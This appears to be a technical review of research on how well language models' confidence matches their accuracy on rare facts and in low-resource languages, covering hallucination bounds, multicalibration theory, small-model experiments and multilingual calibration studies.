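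Besides frequency, the consistency of errors may affect whether a model favours a wrong answer. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment (86 million parameters) gave the correct solution 59.0% of the total probability it assigned to that solution and all the possible errors. When the errors followed a single consistent rule, the correct solution got 48.8%, about what would be expected from its frequency alone.

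A wrong answer gets high confidence only when the model concentrates probability on it instead of spreading it over many answers, and a consistent pattern makes that easier. A pattern like "players come from big cities" might have the same effect as a maths rule, although a maths rule is quite different from a fact about a person.

### Features that mark a name as known

A model might also answer too readily because it recognises a name, even when it has not learned the particular fact. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs of this recognition inside Google's Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at a time.

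They tested players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. In the base models, some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. The best features separated known from unknown names in all four categories. In the 2-billion-parameter model, one feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and another on the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

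The researchers then changed these features in the instruction-tuned version of the same model and asked it 100 questions about unknown entities. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, the model declined to answer almost every question. When they removed that feature's direction from the model's weights, it declined far less often. Strengthening the "known" feature had a slight effect on average, but in one example it led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

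The features also affected how the model retrieved facts. The attention heads that copy a fact to the answer normally attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced this attention even for known names, and strengthening the "known" feature increased it.

Ferrando and colleagues changed the features directly and showed that they influence what the model does. This suggests one way a model might come to give a wrong answer about a rare entity. If an obscure person has a familiar-looking name, the "unknown" feature may stay inactive, and the model may answer even though it has little information to retrieve. Ferrando and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Their interventions were also about twice as large as the internal activity they were added to, so the features may matter less in normal use.

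Declining to answer isn't the same as having low confidence. The study comes closest to measuring confidence with a question asking the model whether it is sure it knows an entity. Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "yes" even for unknown entities, and strengthening the "known" feature pushed it slightly further towards "yes".

The researchers also found a feature in Gemma 2B IT, an earlier instruction-tuned model, that separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73 on questions the model didn't decline. So the model's internal activity carried some information about likely errors even when it answered.

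### People the model has never seen

Zucchet and colleagues studied the extreme case of rarity, people who don't appear in the training data at all. They trained small models (44 million parameters by default, excluding token embeddings) from scratch on artificial biographies. Each invented person had a unique name and six attributes, such as birthplace, university and employer. The biographies varied the wording of these facts, and the researchers tested the models with wordings that hadn't appeared in training for that person. The models had no post-training, so any overconfidence must come from next-token training itself.

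A model that knows nothing about a person should base its probabilities on how common each attribute is overall. If there were 300 equally common birthplaces, it should give each a probability of 1/300. Its average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the right answer, would then be about 5.7. If it instead put 90% on one arbitrary city and divided the rest equally, its average loss would rise to about 8.0. A loss above 5.7 shows that the model is too confident in wrong answers.

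Early in training, the models learned only how common each attribute was, and for a while they made almost no progress on individual people. When they began to learn who was born where, they also started to give confident wrong answers about people who weren't in the training data. They were less confident about these people than about those in the training data, but still overconfident. The YAGO study found a similar pattern for rare entities in instruction-tuned models.

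This result complicates the explanation based on famous answers. Every person appeared equally often in the main experiments, so the model could become overconfident about people it had never seen without having trained on any celebrities. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that such errors may accompany accurate recall in current models. Perhaps a new name partly matches names the model has learned, so the model retrieves an answer even when it has stored nothing about that person.

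When training was short or the population was large, models ended up with more knowledge if the distribution was uneven, with some people appearing more often than others. The frequent examples helped models sooner develop the mechanism for recalling facts, which they could then use for less frequent people. Overshadowing experiments would miss this benefit because they measure only the errors that a common fact causes.

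A person absent from the training data isn't quite the same as a rarely documented person, about whom the model has at least some information. The artificial data may also exaggerate the problem. If the same people recur throughout training, a model is rarely penalised for treating a new name as a familiar one. Ordinary web text constantly introduces people who appear once or twice, and overconfidence about them raises the training loss. A large base model may therefore learn to be more cautious about unfamiliar names than these small models did.

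## Does next-token training calibrate a model on rare facts?

Next-token training should in principle calibrate a model on rare facts, at least for groups of facts that the model can recognise from the context. In practice the effect is weak, because rare facts contribute so little to the average loss that a model can be badly overconfident about them and still have close to the lowest possible loss. No theorem so far guarantees that a base model is calibrated on rare facts. The best-known result in this area, that calibrated models must hallucinate, assumes calibration rather than proving it.

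### Why it should work

Pretraining minimises the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that in a context $c$ the next token is $y$ with probability $p(y \mid c)$, and the model gives it probability $q(y \mid c)$. The expected loss in that context splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{-\sum_y p(y \mid c) \log p(y \mid c)}_{\text{unavoidable}} + \underbrace{\sum_y p(y \mid c) \log \frac{p(y \mid c)}{q(y \mid c)}}_{\text{cost of wrong probabilities}}$$

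The second part is zero if the model's probabilities match the true ones, and positive otherwise. A model with the lowest possible loss therefore matches the true distribution in every context, not just on average. For example, if the context names a minor cartoonist, the model's probabilities are right for that cartoonist. Such a model would be calibrated within every group that the context reveals, so it would be multicalibrated for those groups.

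The "true" distribution here is the distribution of the text, which may contain mistakes. If a third of the texts that mention a singer's birthplace name the same wrong place, the best model gives that place a probability of one third.

More seriously, no real model can match the distribution exactly. Texts that state a person's birthday nearly always give the right date. To match them, a model would have to be nearly certain of the birthday of anyone a text might mention, but it can't learn dates that its training data doesn't contain.

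If someone's birthday is undocumented, the best a model can do is spread its probability evenly over 365 days (ignoring leap years and seasonal patterns). Its confidence in each date is then 0.27%, which is also the chance that the date is right. The model is perfectly calibrated, but any date it generates will be wrong 364 times out of 365. Next-token training favours this even spread because putting most of the probability on one arbitrary date would raise the expected loss, as it would for the birthplaces of Zucchet and colleagues' invented people.

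In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a post-trained model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. The model should have declined, but its three different answers suggest that it wasn't very confident in any of them.

### How little an error in the tail costs

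Consider again a model that is 70% confident in answers about rare entities and right 25% of the time. Compared with a confidence of 25%, this costs (in nats, the unit of log loss with natural logarithms):

$$0.25 \ln\frac{0.25}{0.70} + 0.75 \ln\frac{0.75}{0.30} \approx -0.26 + 0.69 = 0.43 \text{ nats per case}$$

If such cases make up 0.1% of the training data, they raise the average loss by only 0.0004 nats. Raising the probability of every correct next token by a relative 0.04%, for example from 50% to 50.02%, would lower the loss by the same amount. Their true share may be even lower, because most tokens don't settle any fact.

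Smaller errors add much less to the log loss. A confidence of 30% where 25% is right adds 0.006 nats per case. The gap is a ninth as large as in the first example, but the added loss is only about a seventieth as large. A confidence of 99% where 25% is right adds 2.9 nats per case, so the log loss discourages extreme overconfidence in the tail much more than moderate overconfidence.

Rare facts have little effect on the average loss, but training still responds to them. Each time the model is too confident about a rare entity and the training text contradicts its prediction, the next update lowers that confidence a little. Many such updates might be enough if the model could adjust its confidence on rare entities separately. But the same parameters also affect predictions about common facts, which produce far more updates. Training can therefore favor a change that slightly improves those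 predictions, even if it makes the model much too confident about rare entities. Something like this may have happened in Zucchet and colleagues' small models, which became overconfident about people they had never seen as they learned to recall facts about people they had seen.

### What loss minimisation guarantees

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, asked what follows if a network does about as well as any network of its size can, even if its predictions are far from the true distribution. They studied networks that predict the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Their theorem covers every group that a small network with $k$ nodes (artificial neurons) can pick out from the input and the prediction. They worked mainly with the squared loss but extended the results to the log loss.

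The proof starts with a network whose predictions are off on average for some group. Let $\beta$ be the gap between the group's mean prediction and mean outcome, multiplied by the group's share of the data. A small correction to the predictions for that group lowers the squared loss by at least $\beta^2$. The corrected predictor is also a neural network, with only $k+2$ more nodes than the original.

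The second step is that the extra nodes usually don't help much. The best achievable loss never rises as networks get larger, and it always lies between 0 and 1, so it can't fall by a sizeable amount very often. For all but at most $(k+2)/\alpha$ network sizes, adding $k+2$ nodes lowers the best loss by no more than $\alpha$. At any of these sizes, a network whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the best must satisfy, for every group:

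$$|\beta| \le \sqrt{\alpha + \varepsilon}$$

If $\beta$ were larger, correcting the group would reduce the loss by more than is possible. The result doesn't hold for every kind of model. For example, the logistic regression model with the lowest loss can be miscalibrated.

The guarantee is weak for rare facts because $\beta$ shrinks with the size of the group. A bound of 0.01 on $\beta$ allows any error on a group that makes up less than 1% of the data. If the tail is 0.1% of the data and the model is 45 points overconfident on it, $\beta$ is 0.00045. Ruling this out would require $\alpha + \varepsilon$ to be below 0.0000002. For groups that a 1,000-node network can recognise, the theorem would then exclude up to five billion network sizes from its guarantee.

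These figures are too pessimistic, because the proof uses a very cautious correction. Lowering the group's confidence from 70% to 25% would reduce the squared loss by 0.001 × 0.45², or about 0.0002, which is a thousand times the reduction used in the proof. This relaxes the requirement on $\alpha + \varepsilon$ to about 0.0002 and lowers the number of excluded sizes to about five million. Even so, the network must come very close to the best loss for its size before the theorem guarantees anything about a tail this small.

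The theorem also assumes unlimited data and computing power, and doesn't show that ordinary training finds a network with near-minimal loss. Błasiok and colleagues warn against concluding that optimising the loss automatically gives fairness, since the protection is weaker for smaller groups. They see a possible link to language models, most of which pass through their training data only once. Each document is then new to the model, so training comes closer to minimising the expected loss on unseen text.

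A small network must also be able to recognise the group, which for rare entities usually means judging by the name. Ferrando and colleagues found features in base models that were active mainly on known names or mainly on unknown ones, which suggests that a simple add-on could identify many rare entities.

Błasiok and colleagues knew of no experiment that had measured multicalibration in large networks trained on massive datasets. Their theory suggests that such measurements would be useful, because if developers find a group on which a model is miscalibrated, correcting the miscalibration will also lower the loss.

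### A condition at one threshold

Kalai and colleagues give a simpler argument for why base models should be calibrated. They consider only the answers to which a model assigns more than a threshold probability, which for birthdays is 1/364, or one divided by the number of wrong dates. Their measure of miscalibration, $\delta$, is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to those answers and how often the answer in the training text is one of them.

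Suppose we multiply the probability of every answer above the threshold by a factor $s$, then rescale so that the probabilities for each question add up to 1. At $s = 1$, which changes nothing, the slope of the log loss as a function of $s$ has size $\delta$. If $\delta$ isn't zero, a factor slightly above or below 1 would lower the loss. Any model flexible enough to approximate this adjustment should therefore have a small $\delta$ after training.

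This condition does not ensure calibration within groups of questions, as the earlier example of 900 common and 100 rare questions shows. Suppose all 1,000 questions ask for birthdays, and the model always puts 70% on one date and spreads the other 30% over the remaining 364. Each of those gets about 0.08%, which is below the threshold of 0.27%. The favoured date is right for 75% of the well-known people and 25% of the obscure ones. That averages to 70% over all the questions, so the model meets the condition even though it is overconfident about the obscure people.

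The model puts 70% of its probability on dates above the threshold, and the correct date is among them for 70% of the questions, so $\delta$ is zero. Yet the model is 45 points overconfident about obscure people. No single scaling factor can fix this, because confidence should rise slightly for well-known people and fall a lot for obscure ones.

Kalai and colleagues describe $\delta$ as a weaker measure than the ECE, which covers every level of confidence. They also note that a model with no knowledge of the language could get a $\delta$ of zero by giving every possible text the same probability.

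Their argument extends to a group if the model can adjust its confidence on that group separately. The slope of the loss is then the group's gap times its share of the data. For the 100 rare questions this is 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045, and for a tail of 0.1% with the same gap it would be 0.00045. This product is the same quantity as $\beta$ in the multicalibration theorem. Under both arguments, training pushes the model toward calibration on groups it can recognise, and the push weakens as the group gets smaller.

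### From facts seen once to facts never seen

Other theoretical work concerns how often a calibrated model must generate plausible false statements, or hallucinations. It relies on Good-Turing estimation, a 1950s method for estimating how likely the next observation is to be something new.

Suppose the training data consists of $n$ documents, drawn independently, that each state one fact. Fact $i$ appears in any given document with probability $p_i$, so the chance that none of the documents states it is $(1-p_i)^n$. The missing mass is the probability that the next document will state a fact that the training data doesn't contain. Its expected value is:

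$$E[\text{missing mass}] = \sum_i p_i (1-p_i)^n$$

The chance that fact $i$ appears exactly once is $n p_i (1-p_i)^{n-1}$. The monofact rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by $n$, so its expected value is:

$$E[\text{monofact rate}] = \sum_i p_i (1-p_i)^{n-1}$$

The two sums differ only in the exponent, and their difference is at most $1/n$. Intuitively, a document's fact would be new to someone who had read the rest of the collection exactly when it appears in no other document. The share of documents whose fact appears nowhere else is therefore a good estimate of how often the next document will contain a new fact.

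If 200 of 1,000 documents each state a fact found in no other document, about 20% of further documents should state facts missing from all 1,000. This estimate of the missing mass becomes more precise as the data grows. With a million documents, it's within about 0.7 percentage points of the true value at least 99% of the time.

The monofact rate is the share of documents whose fact appears only once, which can differ greatly from the share of distinct facts that appear only once. Suppose 50 facts appear once each and another 50 appear 19 times each, which makes 1,000 documents. Half of the facts are monofacts, but the monofact rate is 5%.

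### The bound on hallucination

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) combines this estimate with the assumption that the model is calibrated. If 20% of new documents state facts that aren't in the training data, a calibrated model should put about 20% of its probability on unseen statements. Nothing in the training data distinguishes the true unseen statements from the false ones, which vastly outnumber them, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements.

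With probability at least $1-\eta$, their bound is:

$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \text{monofact rate} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{3r}{\eta} - \sqrt{\frac{6 \ln(6/\eta)}{n}}$$

Here $r$ is the largest possible ratio of true statements to false ones, and $n$ is the number of documents. The last two terms are small if false statements far outnumber true ones and the training set is large.

The bound applies to a model that generates text without a prompt. It assumes that each document states at most one fact, that the training data contains no errors, and that there are many more possible falsehoods than facts. It also assumes that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This last assumption restricts the theorem to arbitrary facts, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday, rather than facts that follow from rules, such as arithmetic.

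Kalai and Vempala also show that the bound can't be improved much. They describe an algorithm that generates a random fact from its training data most of the time and a random unseen statement at the monofact rate. The algorithm is nearly calibrated, and its hallucination rate is no higher than the monofact rate.

For birthdays, though, one of the "small" terms, $3r/\eta$, is large. Each right date has 364 wrong alternatives, so $r$ is 1/364, and the term is 0.82 at 99% certainty. The bound would be below zero unless nearly every document contained a monofact.

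The 2025 theorem by Kalai and colleagues works better here, and it also allows for questions and "I don't know" answers. They use the model as a classifier that accepts an answer as valid if the model gives it a probability above a threshold, and they test it on an equal mix of valid answers and random errors. The model's error rate when it generates answers is at least twice the classifier's error rate, minus the miscalibration $\delta$ and a small term. With undocumented birthdays, the classifier is wrong about half the time, so if $\delta$ is small, the model is nearly always wrong.

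The resulting bound replaces the troublesome term with 2/364, or about 0.005. With 100 million training examples, it also subtracts a sampling term of about 0.015. If 20% of those examples state a birthday that appears only once, a base model with a $\delta$ of zero should give wrong birthdays at least 18% of the time.

The rate also depends on the type of fact. Kalai and Vempala extend their bound to several types, each with its own monofact rate and miscalibration. Public meeting notes and personal posts may contain many details that appear nowhere else. The titles of books and articles usually appear many times, so the bound doesn't imply that models will invent references. Models still invent them, perhaps because they lack the capacity to store every title.

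Bounding the error separately for each type of fact assumes that the model is calibrated within each type. A low log loss doesn't guarantee this, as another of Kalai and Vempala's examples shows. They imagine a model that outputs the single word "yay" 99% of the time and otherwise generates text as before. It hallucinates less than 1% of the time and is grossly miscalibrated, but its loss is at most 4.6 nats per document higher, which is a small increase for a long document.

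### Calibrated statements and calibrated answers

In Kalai and Vempala's bound, a model is calibrated if the statements that it generates with probability $z$ occur in text with an average probability of $z$. This definition doesn't involve answering questions, and it is connected to truth only because the text is assumed to be free of errors. A reliability diagram instead shows whether a model's confidence in an answer matches the chance that the answer is right.

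A system's confidence in its answers can be calibrated even if the probabilities it assigns to text are not. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and responds "I don't know" to everything else. If it's fully confident in the answers it gives, its confidence is perfectly calibrated, because those answers are all right. A text generator built on the same principle would only repeat facts from its training data. With a monofact rate of 20%, it would be miscalibrated by about 20 points or more in the sense of the bound, because it assigns no probability to the new facts that make up a fifth of the text.

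Calibration of generated statements can also hide errors on rare facts. Suppose a model generates each of two statements with a probability of one in a million. If one occurs in text 1.9 times per million documents and the other 0.1 times, their average frequency matches the model's probability, so the model counts as calibrated on the pair even though it generates the rarer statement ten times too often.

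Both papers reprint OpenAI's diagrams of GPT-4's confidence in the letters of multiple-choice options, before and after post-training. Kalai and Vempala note in their caption that calibration on these letters differs from the calibration they study. Good calibration on an exam therefore doesn't establish that the bound applies to GPT-4's base model.

The two meanings are more similar for questions. In the birthday example above, where the model favours one date per question, $\delta$ is the absolute difference between the model's mean confidence in the favoured date and its accuracy. But both are averaged over all questions, so $\delta$ can be zero even when the model is badly miscalibrated on rare facts.

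### Tests on small models

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025; published in PNAS in February 2026) tests how the three quantities in the bound vary together. To control the monofact rate, Miao and Kearns copied each fact a random number of times and drew the training data from the copies. The number of copies followed a Pareto distribution, so most facts had few copies and a few had very many. By changing the distribution's shape, they could produce data ranging from full of repeats to nearly every fact appearing once.

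The first models were bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each model trained on 10,000 lists of facts from IMDb, then generated 10,000 of its own. Each list had an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. A model trained on two films with the same co-star but different directors can easily combine them into a false list.

As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%, and miscalibration rose too. These results fit together because the bound allows a 50% hallucination rate at a 100% monofact rate only if miscalibration is at least about 50%. When there were fewer monofacts, miscalibration shrank towards zero among the statements to which the models gave the lowest probabilities.

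In Miao and Kearns's experiments, bigram models trained to predict the next item were less well calibrated when their data contained more rare facts. This is some evidence against the idea that such training ensures calibration on rare facts, but it is limited because bigram models are much too simple to represent a whole list, and because Miao and Kearns measured the calibration of generated statements. They introduce calibration as a match between a statement's rating and the share of statements with that rating that are factual, but they calculate Kalai and Vempala's measure.

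They then fine-tuned four pretrained models, two versions of T5 and two of GPT-2, on 10,000 artificial biographies. The models learned the facts through ordinary next-token prediction during fine-tuning, not in pretraining, and were not assistants. Monofact rates ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and the models again hallucinated less when fewer facts appeared only once.

#### Repeating some of the examples

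The bound allows a more miscalibrated model to hallucinate less. Miao and Kearns tried to produce this effect by repeating a few training examples. In one test with T5-small, where the monofact rate was 27.65%, they repeated a random 5% of the examples ten times during the last third of training. Miscalibration rose, and hallucination fell by about 40%. They think the model became overconfident about the repeated facts and so generated fewer uncertain statements.

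Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same as before the repetition began, but it would have kept improving slowly without the repetition.

The timing mattered, and in opposite ways for the two kinds of model:

| Models | Repetition early in training | Repetition late in training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small, T5-large | Little effect on hallucination | Less hallucination | Little effect |
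| GPT-2 medium, GPT-2 large | Less hallucination (by 8–10%) | More hallucination | Little effect |

The 40% figure comes from T5-small. T5 has one part that processes the input and another that generates the output, while GPT-2 uses a single part for both, as most current chatbots do. The GPT-2 results are therefore probably a better guide to current models, and they show a much smaller benefit.

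The bound only sets a minimum hallucination rate, so it is compatible with all of these outcomes. Miscalibration lowers that minimum, but hallucination falls only if the model moves probability from false statements to true ones. Miao and Kearns acknowledge that repetition may also make a model bring up the repeated facts when they aren't relevant. They didn't report whether confidence in answers about the remaining rare facts became better or worse calibrated.

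### Newer versions of the bound

If calibration forces a model to hallucinate, giving up calibration might seem to be a way out. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that it usually isn't. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it generates a statement that isn't in its training data. With error-free training data, every hallucination must be such a statement. In the other direction, they prove that with probability at least $1-\eta$:

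$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \text{innovation rate} \times \left(1 - \frac{K}{\eta \, U}\right)$$

Here $K$ is the largest possible number of facts and $U$ is the number of statements that the training data doesn't contain. If there are a million unseen statements for each possible fact, at least 99.99% of the model's new statements are false with 99% probability. The proof still assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, but it doesn't use calibration. A hallucination rate therefore can't show whether a model is calibrated, since a badly miscalibrated model that says new things will also hallucinate.

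Das and Srivastava also derive a lower bound in terms of missing mass. It needs one assumption fewer than Kalai and Vempala's main bound, and unlike their version without that assumption, it doesn't weaken as the training data grows. However, it divides the missing mass by $K+1$, which makes the lower bound practically zero with a million possible facts, so the result is mainly of theoretical interest.

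The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true suits birthdays better than most other facts. A model that has never read where a minor cartoonist was born may still be able to narrow it down from the cartoonist's name, language and publisher. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, drop the assumption for a set of plausible candidates, each of which has a probability between $a$ and $b$ of being true. Among the candidates that a model generates, they show that:

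$$\frac{a}{1-a} \le \frac{\text{expected true statements}}{\text{expected false statements}} \le \frac{b}{1-b}$$

If every candidate has a 25% chance of being true, the model will generate on average one new truth for every three falsehoods. The monofact rate then limits both how many new truths and how many falsehoods a calibrated model can generate.

One study trained models from two open-weight families to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences. Models trained on data with more monofacts (facts that appear only once) made more correct proposals that weren't in their training data. This relationship weakened when repeated training made the models less calibrated.

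These were scientific tasks with patterns to learn, and the researchers counted correct proposals without checking the model's confidence in each one. But the theory changes what good calibration would look like for many rare facts. For an undocumented birthday, a calibrated model is 0.27% confident in every date. For an undocumented birthplace, it might reasonably be 25% confident in one city, and it would be overconfident only if such guesses were right less than 25% of the time.

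## Are models over- or underconfident in low-resource languages?

In 2022, Ahuja and colleagues reported poor calibration in mBERT and XLM-R, two multilingual models that fill in missing words instead of continuing a text. According to *Beyond the Final Layer*, they found the problem especially in languages with little training text, such as Swahili.

Two larger studies seem to disagree about whether models are over- or underconfident outside English. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, found that accuracy fell about twice as far as confidence outside English, which made models more overconfident. *Beyond the Final Layer* describes one model, LLaMA3, as underconfident outside English and another, Aya, as overconfident in every language. The evidence for overconfidence is stronger. LLaMA3's underconfidence largely disappears in the languages with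 the least text, and it may come from how the researchers measured confidence. Most of the models in both studies are post-trained, and neither study tested rare facts.

### The same questions in 14 languages

Du and colleagues tested 25 decision models, with 26 to 57 billion parameters, on 1,880 English questions and their translations into 13 other languages. Decision models are language models fine-tuned to give a probability for each of several options, for example to decide whether a message is harmful. A model's confidence is the probability it gives to its top-ranked option. Using the same questions in every language removes most differences in difficulty, apart from those that translation introduces.

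The table gives changes from English in percentage points, averaged over the models. The last column is explained below.

| Language | Accuracy | Confidence | Growth in overconfidence | Accuracy above the English threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | +2.7 | 90.0% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | +3.5 | 90.6% |
| Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 | +2.7 | 91.8% |
| Hindi | −4.8 | −2.9 | +2.0 | 91.3% |
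| Chinese | −2.2 | −1.0 | +1.2 | 93.1% |
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | +0.8 | 93.6% |
| Malay | −1.6 | −1.3 | +0.3 | 93.8% |
| Mean of all 13 | −3.5 | −1.8 | +1.6 | 92.6% |

Overconfidence grew in 301 of the 325 combinations of model and language, but only modestly. Mean confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.4 points in English and by roughly 3 to 4 points in Tamil and Swahili.

Errors on some tasks are larger than these averages. On exam-style knowledge questions in Tamil, accuracy fell by about 20 points but confidence fell by only about 12, so overconfidence grew by 8.4 points. On safety questions in Swahili, such as whether a text is toxic, overconfidence grew by 11.6 points. On reasoning questions, accuracy and confidence both fell by 1.4 points on average.

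#### Thresholds set in English

Programs often accept a model's answer only if its confidence is above some threshold. For each model, Du and colleagues found the threshold that gave 95% accuracy among accepted answers in English. When they applied the same thresholds to Tamil, accuracy among accepted answers was 90%, so the share of errors doubled.

Some of that drop could happen even if a model were perfectly calibrated in both languages. Suppose a program accepts only answers with a confidence of at least 77%. In English, 90% of the accepted answers have a confidence of 97% and the other 10% have a confidence of 77%, so 95% of all accepted answers are right. In Tamil, the split is 70% to 30%, so 91% are right. Accuracy is lower in Tamil because more of the accepted answers are at the threshold.

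The models' confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones less well in Tamil (AUROC 0.853) than on the same questions in English (0.895). To get back to 95% accuracy in Tamil, a program could accept only 60% of answers, compared with 86% in English. Alfarano and colleagues (2026) also studied whether thresholds carry over between languages, but they estimated uncertainty from the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

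#### Before decision tuning

Du and colleagues also tested Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Qwen3.5, the three models that the decision models were built on. They call these "untuned bases", but prompted them through a chat template with "thinking" turned off. The models had apparently already been instruction-tuned, so they weren't base models in the usual sense.

Outside English, overconfidence grew by 3.0 points in Gemma 4 and by 2.5 points in each Qwen model, compared with 1.6 to 1.8 points in the decision models built on them. Gemma 4's accuracy was 2.8 points lower outside English, but its confidence was 0.2 points higher. Decision tuning made confidence fall along with accuracy, but by less, and did little to reduce Gemma 4's loss of accuracy.

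The overconfidence therefore didn't begin with decision tuning. Du and colleagues attribute the differences in accuracy between the three models to pretraining, but their experiment can't separate its effects from those of instruction tuning.

#### Temperature scaling

The researchers then tried to correct confidence with temperature scaling, which changes every option's probability $p$ by the same rule:

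$$p_T \propto p^{1/T}$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 makes the probabilities more even. With two options at 90% and 10%, a temperature of 2 changes them to 75% and 25%. The order of the options stays the same. The table gives the ECE in percent, averaged over the models, when the researchers chose the temperature from English answers or from answers in the language itself:

| Language | Uncorrected | 500 English answers | 50 answers in the language | 500 answers in the language |
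|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 4.98 | 3.88 | 3.97 | 2.73 |
| Swahili | 4.26 | 3.61 | 4.45 | 3.11 |
| Thai | 4.95 | 3.52 | 3.94 | 2.70 |
| Mean of all 13 | 4.10 | 3.84 | 4.14 | 2.92 |

With only 50 labelled answers in a language, the correction did not reduce the error on average, but with 500 it removed over a quarter of it.

The overall results make the English temperature look less useful than it was for most models. It cut the ECE of the 13 models built on Gemma 4 from 3.97% to 3.02%, but raised the ECE of the two built on Qwen3.5 from 4.84% to 13.58%. Even a temperature chosen from 500 answers in the right language worsened the calibration of those two models. On average, the English temperature changed 2.7 points of overconfidence in the other languages to 2.1 points of underconfidence.

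These ECEs can't show which languages are better calibrated, because each language has its own mix of tasks. English has an uncorrected ECE of 5.19%, higher than the average for the other languages.

### The case for underconfidence

*Beyond the Final Layer* covers eight families of mostly instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The main test was MMMLU, a human translation of the MMLU exam questions, with 1,000 questions in each of 15 languages. The second test was Belebele, which covers reading comprehension in 122 language varieties. In both, confidence was the probability of the chosen option's letter.

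On MMMLU, seven of the eight model families had a higher ECE outside English than in English. The gap was largest for LLaMA3, whose ECE was 4.6% in English and averaged 23.1% elsewhere. The researchers describe LLaMA3's miscalibration outside English as underconfidence, because its mean confidence there was 34.5% and its accuracy was 41.2%. Aya, which its developers trained for many languages, was overconfident, with a mean confidence of about 77% and fewer than half of its answers correct.

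LLaMA3's average combines quite different languages:

| Language | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Confidence minus accuracy | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61.2% | 58.8% | −2.4 | 4.6% |
| Japanese | 43.0% | 24.0% | −19.0 | 28.4% |
| Korean | 42.5% | 31.2% | −11.3 | 30.9% |
| German | 44.4% | 33.8% | −10.6 | 25.8% |
| Hindi | 39.9% | 31.7% | −8.2 | 28.3% |
| Bengali | 35.2% | 34.6% | −0.6 | 24.9% |
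| Swahili | 32.2% | 31.5% | −0.7 | 23.8% |
| Yoruba | 27.4% | 29.4% | +2.0 | 8.2% |
| Chinese | 23.1% | 23.2% | +0.1 | 41.9% |

LLaMA3 was most underconfident in languages such as Japanese, Korean and German, which all have plenty of text online. In Swahili, Bengali and Yoruba, its mean confidence was within two points of its accuracy. So even if LLaMA3 is generally underconfident outside English, these results aren't evidence that it is underconfident in the languages with the least text.

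#### Why the reported ECEs don't fit

Underconfidence alone can't account for LLaMA3's reported ECE of 41.9% in Chinese, where its accuracy was 23.1%. If a model is underconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE equals its accuracy minus its mean confidence, so the ECE can't exceed the accuracy.

In fact, no combination of overconfidence and underconfidence can produce it, given the other numbers in the paper. Errors within a bin can cancel but never add to one another, so the ECE is at most the average difference between confidence and outcome over single answers. LLaMA3's mean confidence in Chinese was 22.2% on right answers and 23.6% on wrong ones, which gives:

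$$0.231 \times (1 - 0.222) + 0.769 \times 0.236 \approx 0.36$$

The ECE should therefore be no higher than 36%. The researchers warn against interpreting calibration where accuracy is at or below chance, as it is here. They attribute the odd result to confidences clustered near the model's low accuracy, but such clustering should make the ECE small.

Other models' results have the same problem. Mistral answered 0.1% of the Bengali questions correctly, with a reported ECE of 49.7% and a Brier score of 0.117. But a standard Brier score can't be lower than the square of the ECE, which is 0.247 here.

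One possible explanation is that the MMMLU figures give all ten bins equal weight, however few answers a bin contains. A few confident mistakes could then account for most of the ECE. If nearly every answer is wrong and all ten bins are in use, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are about 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, which average 50%. This matches Mistral's result in Bengali and DeepSeek's in Korean, where DeepSeek had an accuracy of 1.1% and an ECE of 49.1%.

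The difference between mean confidence and accuracy is a safer guide here. Its absolute value averages 7 points across LLaMA3's 14 non-English languages, compared with 2.4 in English. LLaMA3 seems worse calibrated outside English, but the reported fivefold difference in ECE may be exaggerated.

#### Which probabilities count as confidence?

According to an appendix to the paper, the researchers calculated probabilities over only the four option letters. Four probabilities that add up to 1 can't all be below 25%, so the confidence in the chosen letter would be at least 25%. Yet LLaMA3's mean confidence was 23.2% in Chinese and 24.0% in Japanese. The main text describes a calculation over every token in the vocabulary, which would allow values below 25%.

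Mistral's accuracy of 0.1% in Bengali is further evidence of this. Random guessing among four letters would give about 25%, so the model's most likely token was probably not one of those letters in most cases.

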